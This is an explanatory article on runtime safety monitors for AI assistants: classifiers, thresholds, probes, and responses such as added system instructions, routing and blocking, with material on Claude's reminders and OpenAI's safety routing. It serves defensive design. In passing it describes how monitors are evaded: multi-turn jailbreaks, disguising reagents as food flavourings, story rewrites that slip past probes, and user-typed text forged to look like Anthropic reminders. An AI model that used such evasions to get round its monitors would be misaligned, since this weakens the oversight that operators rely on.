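# Steering an AI assistant by changing its system prompt when a classifier detects risk

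## How a monitor can change a model's instructions during a conversation

The company or developer that runs an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is called its *operator*. The operator writes a *system prompt*, which tells the model how to behave and normally comes before the conversation. Most users never read it. A system prompt can set a tone, describe a product or forbid certain kinds of help. But the operator has to write it before the user types anything, and so has to guess what the conversation will be about.

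Some operators therefore run a *monitor* alongside the assistant, a separate classifier that estimates risk from the conversation. When the estimate passes a *threshold* chosen by the operator, the monitor raises an *alarm*, and the operator's software gives the model an extra piece of text, the *added instruction*. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, calls this practice "response steering". In its example, when a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the software automatically adds instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply.

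This procedure does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The usual alternative, in-model safety training, changes the weights so that the model behaves safely without added instructions.

### One stream of text

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. This is also true of models trained for chat, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The software around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label and some content. It then turns the list into a single sequence, with special markers that show where each role's text begins. Hugging Face warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

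Four labels cover most of what goes into the stream. *System* marks the operator's instructions, *user* the person's messages and *assistant* the model's own earlier answers. *Tool* marks what comes back when the model runs a search or a program. (Interfaces differ in the details. Anthropic's has no separate tool label, and tool results travel as marked blocks inside a user message.)

The labels also indicate which instructions take priority. OpenAI tells developers that system instructions take precedence over the user's, and that the model treats assistant messages as its own earlier output. Anthropic uses the same ranking. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text. A model gives priority to system text because its training rewarded that, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

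The model retains nothing of the conversation between one answer and the next. Developers call Claude through an interface that Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. That history can include assistant messages that the developer wrote and Claude never produced. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation so that the developer sends only what is new, but the earlier text still goes into the model's input, and OpenAI bills for all of it again at each turn.

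Whoever assembles the model's input can change the instructions between any two turns. In a chat app, the user controls only the content of the user messages, and the operator controls the rest. If the operator rewrites the system prompt after the fourth answer, the model produces the fifth as if the new prompt had been there from the start, because the input is its only record of the conversation.

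### The loop, one step at a time

An invented conversation shows how a monitor can change a model's instructions. The secretary of a running club asks a general-purpose assistant for a short newsletter about a spring race. In the next two messages, the secretary asks about putting each member's first name at the top and about why such newsletters end up in spam folders. In the fourth, the secretary asks for a script that sends the newsletter to every address in a file, a few at a time. These are all ordinary requests for a club secretary. In the fifth message, the secretary mentions that the file now holds 60,000 addresses from a data broker and asks for a script that varies the sender's name and the wording each time so that spam filters cannot match the messages.

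The operator's software receives the user's fifth message and adds it to the conversation history. The model has answered the first four messages but has not begun its fifth answer. For the added instruction to affect that answer, the remaining steps must happen before the model replies, while the user waits.

Anthropic's monitors are Claude models. Some work from a prompt and others are fine-tuned for the job, and several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. A developer can build something similar on a small scale. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* gives a recipe in which the developer's program has a small model check whether text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant. The small model replies in a fixed format with a true-or-false field, and the program uses that value to choose its next step.

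In this invented example, the spam monitor scores each turn between 0 and 1, and the alarm threshold is 0.8. The first four turns score 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12, and the fifth scores 0.91, so only the fifth raises an alarm.

The threshold also affects which harmless users set off the alarm. At 0.1, the alarm would have come one turn earlier, at the request for the mailing script. Many real club secretaries ask those first four questions and then organise their race, and an alarm in such a harmless conversation is a *false alarm*. At 0.95, the monitor would have let the fifth message through, which is a *miss*.

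In the simplest design, the operator writes one text for each kind of harm, and the software picks the text that matches the monitor that raised the alarm. For spam, the operator might write that the latest message may concern unsolicited bulk email, and that the model should not help disguise the sender or evade filters but can still help with mail to people who have agreed to receive it. An operator could also block the answer or send the message to a different model, but neither response works by changing the instructions.

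**The instruction enters the stream.** Write *s* for the system prompt, *u*₁ to *u*₅ for the user's messages, *a*₁ to *a*₄ for the answers so far and *i* for the added instruction. Without an alarm, the model would continue this sequence:

*s*, *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, *u*₃, *a*₃, *u*₄, *a*₄, *u*₅

The operator's software can now rewrite *s* at the front of the conversation, as in Anthropic's account of response steering. It can instead add *i* to the end of *u*₅, inside the user's message, or place *i* after *u*₅ under its own system label. The last option is called a *mid-conversation system message*, an operator instruction placed among the turns. Anthropic made this option available to developers on 28 May 2026, together with Claude Opus 4.8.

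According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a system message added during a conversation has operator-level priority over the user and overrides the original system prompt where the two conflict. Anthropic's listed uses include adding a constraint partway through a long session and giving the model facts that the developer's application has observed. The list does not mention risk monitors, but a monitor's alarm can reasonably be treated as one of those observed facts.

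**The model answers.** It continues the longer sequence. Ideally, it declines to write the filter-evading script and offers help with a mailing list that people have chosen to join, but it may not. The added instruction makes that kind of answer more likely, and an operator has to measure the *compliance rate*, the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction.

There is some evidence that safety text in a system prompt changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions of the claude.ai system prompt than through the developer interface with no system prompt, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Those instructions were in place from the first turn, so the comparison does not show how well a model follows safety text added later, for example at the fifth turn, after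 it has already given four cooperative answers.

A monitor that first recognises the risk at the fifth turn also cannot change those four answers. The user already has the mailing script from the fourth turn, and new instructions can affect only the fifth answer and later ones.

**The operator can keep or withdraw the instruction.** Suppose the sixth message is a mild one about the wording of an unsubscribe line and scores 0.3. If the operator keeps the instruction, the stream ends *u*₅, *i*, *a*₅, *u*₆, and the model answers under the same restriction. If the operator withdraws it, the stream ends *u*₅, *a*₅, *u*₆. In Anthropic's interface, a mid-conversation system message stays by default. In a version still in beta, the developer can set it to expire when the next user message arrives.

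Withdrawing the new instructions does not quite restore the earlier state, because the fifth answer, with its refusal, is still in the history and the model will tend to stay consistent with it. The loop then restarts with the sixth message, and the monitor scores the conversation again.

### Claude's six reminders

The best documented system of this kind in use is the one in Anthropic's Claude apps. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for each of its models, and the one for Claude Opus 5 has a paragraph on "reminders". The paragraph is identical in the versions of 24 July 2026 (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 9 November 2026 (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). (Anthropic translates the titles of these documents but leaves the prompts in English.) The prompt for Anthropic's larger model, Claude Fable 5.1, also has this paragraph.

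In the paragraph, Anthropic tells Claude that it may send reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". It gives six names: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. It also lays down some rules:

- Anthropic will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks Claude to act against its values.
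- Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the end of the person's message. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.
- Users can type text at the end of their own messages, inside tags that may claim to come from Anthropic. Claude should therefore treat tagged text in a user message with caution, especially if it encourages conduct that conflicts with Claude's values.

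Under the first rule, an alarm can only tighten Claude's behaviour, never loosen it. A false alarm may therefore deprive a user of some help that Claude would otherwise have given, but it will not make Claude more willing to do anything dangerous. The rule also gives Claude a simple test for forged reminders, since a supposed message from Anthropic that lifts a restriction cannot be real.

Only some of these reminders are triggered by a classifier, as in the loop above. An older prompt, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), distinguishes more explicitly between reminders sent when a classifier reacts to what the person has just written and those sent when another kind of condition is met. The first version of that prompt, from November 2025, listed five reminders by name. Anthropic described the long-conversation reminder separately, explaining that Claude may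 forget its instructions over a long conversation, and added it to the list in January 2026.

Its purpose has to do with length and not with anything risky that the user has written. A hundred turns about gardening could presumably set it off, and no monitor would need to score them. From the model's side the two cases look much alike, since in both of them new text from the operator turns up partway through. For judging the system they are quite different. With a classifier one can ask how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses, whereas a length rule either fires at the set length or has a bug. (It can still be a bad rule. The long-conversation reminder has drawn complaints from users, among them Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*.)

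Anthropic does not publish which kind of trigger applies to the other five. The name cyber_warning suggests a classifier for hacking and malware. An image_reminder could appear when a classifier flags a picture, or whenever a user uploads one. The prompt does not include the text of any of the six. The standing prompt already forbids help with malicious code, so a cyber_warning may do little more than repeat that rule close to the relevant message, but this is a guess from the name.

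Other parts of Claude's instructions are also unpublished. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt does not mention. The model replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are turned on in the session. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic's own account supports it. In *System prompts*, Anthropic states that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the developer interface, so developers who build on Claude cannot assume that the model comes with the paragraph on reminders.

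Anthropic has also not published thresholds or error rates for the reminders. Its *Our Approach to User Safety* says that its detection models produce both false positives and false negatives, but gives no figures for either. It also says that Anthropic may make these models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and may relax them again after a period with few or no violations. That policy covers filters that can block an answer outright, and Anthropic has not said publicly whether it adjusts the reminders in the same way. The Opus 5 prompt gives one figure for a related system, which sends some queries meant for the Fable models to Opus 5 instead. That system triggers in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests.

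## Building the monitor and setting its threshold

Anthropic has not described the classifiers behind its reminders, but researchers there and elsewhere have described similar monitors in detail. Most of those monitors block answers or flag conversations for human review. An operator who wants to add an instruction instead can build the monitor in much the same way, except that it has to detect the risk before the model starts its answer.

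### What the monitor reads

The monitor that needs the least compute reads only the user's latest message. This is enough to detect a request that is dangerous by itself, but not to assess "now do the same for the second one", whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this weakness a formal definition. A conversation shows *conversational risk accumulation* when it breaks the policy as a whole, a classifier that looks at one turn at a time scores every turn below its threshold, and a classifier with access to the history could still score the conversation above a threshold of its own. Someone might ask for a stranger's employer, then their working hours, then their usual route home. Each answer may be harmless, but together they let the user find the person. (The definition depends on the turn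 classifier. With a poor enough one, nearly every risky conversation qualifies.)

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor the whole conversation, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as monitors on 800 harmless conversations and 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to drop its safety rules. Each model judged the full conversation in one test and only the last five turns in another, and none did better with the full conversation. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right and has a maximum of 1. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 on full conversations and 0.51 on the last five turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored 0.58 and 0.65. The researchers explain this by saying that harmless text dilutes the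 signal. They work for Highflame, which is developing the rival monitor that the paper presents.

Mishra and colleagues got much better results from full conversations. On human-written conversations, a small version of the open monitor Qwen3Guard scored a risky conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, while a larger version had an F1 of only 0.51 in the Highflame test. The two measures are not directly comparable, and conversation length may account for part of the gap, since the human-written conversations had only three user turns each and the median jailbreak in the Highflame test had seven. An operator whose users have long conversations should test the monitor on both the full history and a recent window.

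A monitor can also read the answer. Anthropic's earlier blocking system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation, for instance by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings so that the output looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the input. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the old rate, but even the old rate would have produced only about four in the second test, so the difference could be due to chance.

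A classifier that checks the model's answer raises its alarm rather late for adding an instruction, because the model has already drafted the answer. The operator can hold back the draft, add the instruction and have the model write the answer again, which makes the user wait, or let the answer go out and use the alarm to add the instruction for the next turn.

The second approach would suit a technique that Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), in which Claude is its own monitor. After each answer, Anthropic's software appends a short request for a safety assessment. The servers still hold the results of processing the conversation, so the assessment costs only the short request and a few tokens of reply. With Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones,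 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The yardstick is another classifier, so these figures cannot reveal misuse that both overlook. (Anthropic does report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.)

A monitor need not read text at all. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

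*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

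Such a probe is difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The Anthropic team therefore gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm.

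On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two made different mistakes. Their rankings of the attempts agreed less than those of two separate text classifiers, and the two together let fewer attacks through than either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker who can manipulate the model's final output will have much more trouble manipulating its internal representations.

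Tests at Google DeepMind support only part of this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, their chosen probe missed 2.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories, the probe missed 42% and the prompted model 21%. So probes and text classifiers fail on different inputs, which is a good enough reason to use both, but probes are not harder to fool in general.

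In Anthropic's combined system, the probe scores all traffic, and the suspicious part, about 5.5%, goes to the text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic built it to block answers, but a probe would also suit adding instructions to the prompt, because the model has to process the user's message before it writes anything, and a probe can score the message at that point. The DeepMind probes work on the input alone.

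### What the monitor returns

A yes or no from the monitor is enough to trigger one fixed instruction. If the operator has written different instructions for spam and self-harm, the monitor also has to return a category. A continuous score lets the operator move the threshold later without retraining. Self-assessment returns whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

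Most yes-or-no monitors give a probability to the word "unsafe" over "safe", and an operator can set a threshold on it. This probability measures the monitor's confidence that a text is unsafe, not how bad the text is, so a minor insult can score high if it clearly breaks a strict policy.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors under policies of different strictness. Its test set has 4,000 items, half of them user prompts and half prompts with answers. Human annotators checked each item's severity rating on a five-level scale from benign to extreme. A strict policy treats everything above benign as unsafe, a moderate policy also allows the low level, and a loose policy allows both low and moderate. Existing monitors did well under one policy and badly under another, even after the researchers tuned a separate threshold for each policy.

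Their own monitor, FlexGuard, returns a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Public training data mostly has only safe and unsafe labels, so they had a large language model score each item against a written rubric, with 20 points to each severity level. They then rescaled the scores to fit the original labels, with safe items at 0–40 and unsafe ones at 40–100. For example, a safe item with a raw score of 70 ends up at 28, and an unsafe item with a raw score of 10 ends up at 46. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores and the reasoning behind them, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right category and giving a score close to the target.

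An operator can use FlexGuard with fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies, or choose thresholds on a small labelled sample of its own. These are the F1 scores on user prompts, out of 100:

| Monitor | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from a sample | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Doubao-1.8, prompted with the policy | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
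| GPT-5, prompted with the policy | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, thresholds from a sample | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |

Qwen3Guard is nearly as good as FlexGuard under the strict policy but 11 points worse under the loose one. Training on scores seems to account for most of FlexGuard's steadiness across policies. When Ding and colleagues rewarded only the category during reinforcement learning, FlexGuard's average over the three policies fell from 81.8 to 69.7.

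FlexGuard's advantage is smaller on older public tests with fixed yes-or-no labels, where it averaged 84.0 on prompts and an earlier monitor, BingoGuard, averaged 84.4. A language model also drafted the new test's severity ratings before people corrected them, which may favour a monitor that learned from a language model's ratings. The data is all in English and consists of single prompts, not conversations. FlexGuard is good evidence that an operator can use one monitor with several thresholds, but the operator still has to turn a series of scores into a decision about a conversation.

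### Combining the turns

In the club secretary's conversation, the six messages scored 0.01, 0.01, 0.06, 0.12, 0.91 and 0.30, and the threshold was 0.8. Four simple rules give these running scores:

| Rule | After turn 4 | After turn 5 | After turn 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest score | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Maximum so far | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Average so far | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Decaying sum | 0.18 | 1.05 | 1.14 |

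The latest score has no memory and the maximum never forgets. The average misses the spam request altogether, because four innocent questions outweigh it. For the decaying sum, the software multiplies the old total by a factor, here 0.8, and adds the new score:

*R*ₜ = 0.8 *R*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ

This rule can catch a user who never writes a single alarming message. If every turn scores 0.2, neither the latest score nor the maximum will reach 0.8, but the decaying sum passes it on the eighth turn and levels off near 1. A nurse who asks careful questions about overdoses may also score 0.2 each time, and will set off the alarm on the same turn. The table also shows that the sum rose after the sixth message, although that message was much milder than the fifth. The sum makes sense only if the monitor scores each turn separately. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation each time, adding up its scores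 counts earlier messages more than once.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that the trouble with averages is general. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average of the turns is 0.5, whether there are four of them or twenty. Corll proposes a different formula for simple monitors that match lists of suspicious phrases:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + bonuses

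The bonuses apply when matches come from several categories, when scores rise steadily, or when the user keeps repeating nearly the same message. With a threshold of 0.7, a conversation with four turns at 0.5 raises an alarm because its overall score is 0.95, while one with three clean turns followed by a turn at 0.3 scores only 0.41 and doesn't raise one. On held-out data, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and raised false alarms in 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations.

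Corll assembled nearly all of those attacks from known attack phrases. The method caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. The score also rises with the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, so harmless messages lower it. Applied literally to a one-message conversation, the formula turns a single weak match worth 0.3 into a total score of 0.75, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

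The same difficulty arises within a single long message. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on inputs of up to a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. One that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long inputs. The probe they chose averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless inputs. An operator could similarly use the highest average over any three turns in a row, though these error rates may not carry over.

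One can also train a small network to combine the turns. The DeepContext monitor of Albrethsen and colleagues converts each message into a list of numbers and passes it to a recurrent network, which updates a running state at every turn. This resembles the decaying sum, except that training determines how much of the past to keep. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks and had an F1 of 0.84, compared with an F1 of 0.67 for the best of nine other monitors. It took 4.2 turns on average to raise the alarm and added about 19 milliseconds per turn. Some of its training data came from the same collections as the test data, but the conversations were different.

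Mishra and colleagues tried both a hand-weighted score and a trained network. The score combined how far a conversation had drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the model had disclosed, and whether its refusals were becoming rarer. On their synthetic test, it ranked a risky conversation above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A small recurrent network that used these signals and a few others reached 92% on human-written conversations after training only on synthetic ones. The risky and harmless human-written conversations came from different collections, so part of the 92% may reflect differences in style.

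Risk can also build up over separate conversations, and a monitor that starts afresh each time has no record of the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution. A model trained for safety reasoning writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, which at present means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long it should stay in use.

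OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often it gave the intended safe response. Within one long conversation, the rate rose by 50% for risk of suicide or self-harm and by 16% for risk of harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% and 52% respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20 safe responses in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 90. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of such context, and the published figures do not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the summaries.

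In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note about a user carries over into that user's later conversations. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries.

### Ending an alarm

Suppose a user's messages score 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.83. If the software uses a single threshold of 0.8 and ignores earlier scores, it adds the instruction after the first, third and fifth messages and withdraws it after the second and fourth. The assistant's manner then changes with every message, for no reason the user can see.

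A monitor can avoid this by using separate thresholds to start and end an alarm, as a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The operator might start the alarm at 0.8 and end it only when the score falls below 0.4. The alarm then stays on for all five messages.

Two thresholds do not help the club secretary's case. The sixth message, about an unsubscribe line, scores 0.30 and would end the alarm at once, although one mild message is thin evidence that the user has given up on 60,000 bought addresses. The operator can require several low scores in a row, or can let the highest score fade gradually:

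*M*ₜ = the larger of *s*ₜ and 0.8 *M*ₜ₋₁

If the later messages are mild, the fading maximum falls from 0.91 at the fifth turn to 0.73, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.37, so the alarm ends at the ninth turn. Unlike the decaying sum, it never rises after a message that scores below its current level. But it also never adds up small signals, so an operator might use a sum to raise the alarm and a fading maximum to end it.

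The right rule for ending the alarm also depends on what the monitor reads. If it reads the whole conversation, the fifth message is still in its input at the twentieth turn and may keep the score high indefinitely. If it reads the model's answers, the score can drop just because the added instruction made the model refuse. Removing the instruction at that point could let the same request succeed when the user asks again. It seems safer to decide when to end the alarm from the user's messages alone.

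A monitor that detects changes of subject has a related flaw. *HoloAegis* (2026) keeps two running averages of a conversation's content, one quick to adapt and one slow, and raises an alert when they point in sufficiently different directions. This can catch a sudden turn towards a dangerous subject, but if the user stays on it, the slow average catches up and the alert ends.

How fast an alarm should fade depends on the harm. Mishra and colleagues recommend gradually giving old disclosures less weight in very long sessions, so that the score reflects recent exposure. This is reasonable for a user's state of mind but less so for a stranger's address, which the user still has an hour later. Researchers mostly measure how quickly a monitor raises an alarm, so operators will have to test the rule for ending one on their own conversations.

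### Setting the threshold when risk is rare

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are risky. Its monitor detects 95% of the risky conversations and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. Because 999,000 conversations are harmless, it raises 9,990 false alarms and only 950 correct ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *q* is the share of conversations that are risky, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

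share of alarms that are right = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than better detection does. If the monitor caught all 1,000 risky conversations, that share would still be only about 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise the share to about 49%.

Published test results usually look much better than this because attacks make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Corll reports that 81.5% of alarms were correct in a test where about 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were risky, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 7% of alarms correct. DeepContext reports 86% in a test where one conversation in five was an attack. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct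 if one conversation in a thousand were risky.

Developers of large systems therefore often start from the false-alarm rate they can accept. For many of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted error. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions, where they consider an occasional mistake acceptable.

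Those weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of errors, so a miss can count for more than a false alarm even though false alarms have the larger weight. With 1,000 risky conversations and 999,000 harmless ones, a single miss changes the miss rate about a thousand times as much as a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. After the weighting, one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms. Operators may disagree with that ratio, but it is more useful to debate than a threshold of 0.8, and it should depend on what a false alarm does to the conversation.

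These calculations treat each conversation as one test. A monitor that checks every message tests a long conversation many times. If it has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 turns is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. If all the harmless conversations in the example were that long, there would be about 29,500 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are right would drop from 49% back to 3%. To keep the rate at 0.1% for the whole conversation, the monitor could afford only about one false alarm in 30,000 turns.

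In practice, a monitor's errors within a conversation are correlated, because consecutive messages usually share a subject and writing style, and a monitor that reads the history processes mostly the same text each time. A harmless word that causes a false alarm at turn 4 will probably cause another at turn 5. In the extreme case, the same 0.1% of conversations would set off the monitor at every turn and the rest never would, so the rate per conversation would stay at 0.1%. The true rate is between 0.1% and 3%, and an operator can find it only by counting alarms over whole conversations.

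When errors are correlated, fewer people get false alarms, but those people get them repeatedly. Corll's false alarms came largely from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. A security student could therefore get about ten times as many false alarms as someone who sends ordinary coding prompts, even if the average rate looks acceptable. Misses cluster in the same way. If a monitor misses a risky request because of how the user phrases it, another 29 messages in that style may not give it 29 independent chances to detect the risk.

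## Choosing what an alarm does

A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the assistant's answer to a harmless user slightly stiff, but it may lose the user an afternoon's work if it blocks the answer. An operator should therefore decide what an alarm does before setting the classifier's threshold.

The operator's software can add an instruction, send the message to another model (*routing*), block the answer, or show the user a notice and leave the model alone.

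| Response | What it guarantees | Cost to a harmless user | When it can act | Does it need the model's cooperation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added instruction | Nothing | A more cautious answer than necessary | Before an answer | Fully |
| Routing | The original model does not answer | A weaker, slower or unfamiliar answer | Before an answer | Not the original model's, but often the new one's |
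| Blocking | No more of the answer reaches the user | No answer, or half of one | Before or during an answer | No |
| Notice | The notice appears on the screen | A distraction | At any time | No, but it needs the user's |

If the model ignores an added instruction, the alarm has no effect. But the model can also correct the monitor's mistakes. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses as a sign of danger. The model has the whole conversation in its input, and a well-written instruction lets it give the nurse most of what she needs, whereas a block would give her nothing.

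Blocking works whatever the model writes, because the software stops passing text to the user. It can also respond to evidence that appears only in the answer. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, and one alarm stops everything that follows. OpenAI also stops unsafe answers during generation in its GPT-5.6 models. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the output pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it resume. A block partway through an answer comes too late for the sentences the user has already read.

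Routing usually adds some delay. The new model can't reuse any results stored for the old one, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning.

The mildest response to an alarm is to show the user a notice. ChatGPT reminds users to take a break during long sessions, though the reminder is triggered by session length rather than a classifier. A notice can also go to someone else. OpenAI may alert a parent when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats, but human review makes the alert too slow to affect the assistant's next answer.

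In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor caught 950 of 1,000 risky conversations and raised 9,990 false alarms. Assume, pessimistically, that without any safeguard the model would give a harmful answer in all 1,000. Blocking would leave 50 harmful answers, in the conversations the monitor missed. An added instruction would leave more, depending on how often the model follows it. A compliance rate of 90% would leave 145 harmful answers, and 99% would leave about 60. At 99%, the operator would gain more from a better monitor than from switching to blocking. Blocking would also withhold answers in 9,990 harmless conversations.

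### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to manipulate them.

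By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the router on a wider range of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the models it switches to as a variant called gpt-5-chat-safety.

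If each message is routed separately and a user's scores keep crossing the threshold, as in the earlier example, two models take turns answering. Each has the other's answers in its history, labelled as its own. Turley's statement describes the switch as temporary but doesn't include a rule for when it ends.

Many harmless users objected to being switched to a different model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who wanted to stay with the model they had chosen, often GPT-4o, but were switched to a more conservative one whenever a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. "Emotional" is a very broad category for an alarm. Someone writing about a bereavement is usually in no danger, and may mind a change in the assistant's manner mid-conversation more than a programmer would.

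OpenAI soon changed where the router sent sensitive messages. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) explains that those written to non-reasoning models would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond more quickly. OpenAI had just updated that model to handle distress better (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI, 2025). The router now mattered mostly to people who had chosen a different model.

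OpenAI retired those models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking) from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That May, OpenAI described handling distress through training and safety summaries, and did not mention routing. Those summaries go into the model's input, so they are closer to an added instruction than to a change of model. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included mental-health tests of the models themselves. It is unclear whether a safety router for emotional conversations still runs in late 2026, but OpenAI has shifted its emphasis to the model the user is already talking to.

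### The fallback from Claude Fable

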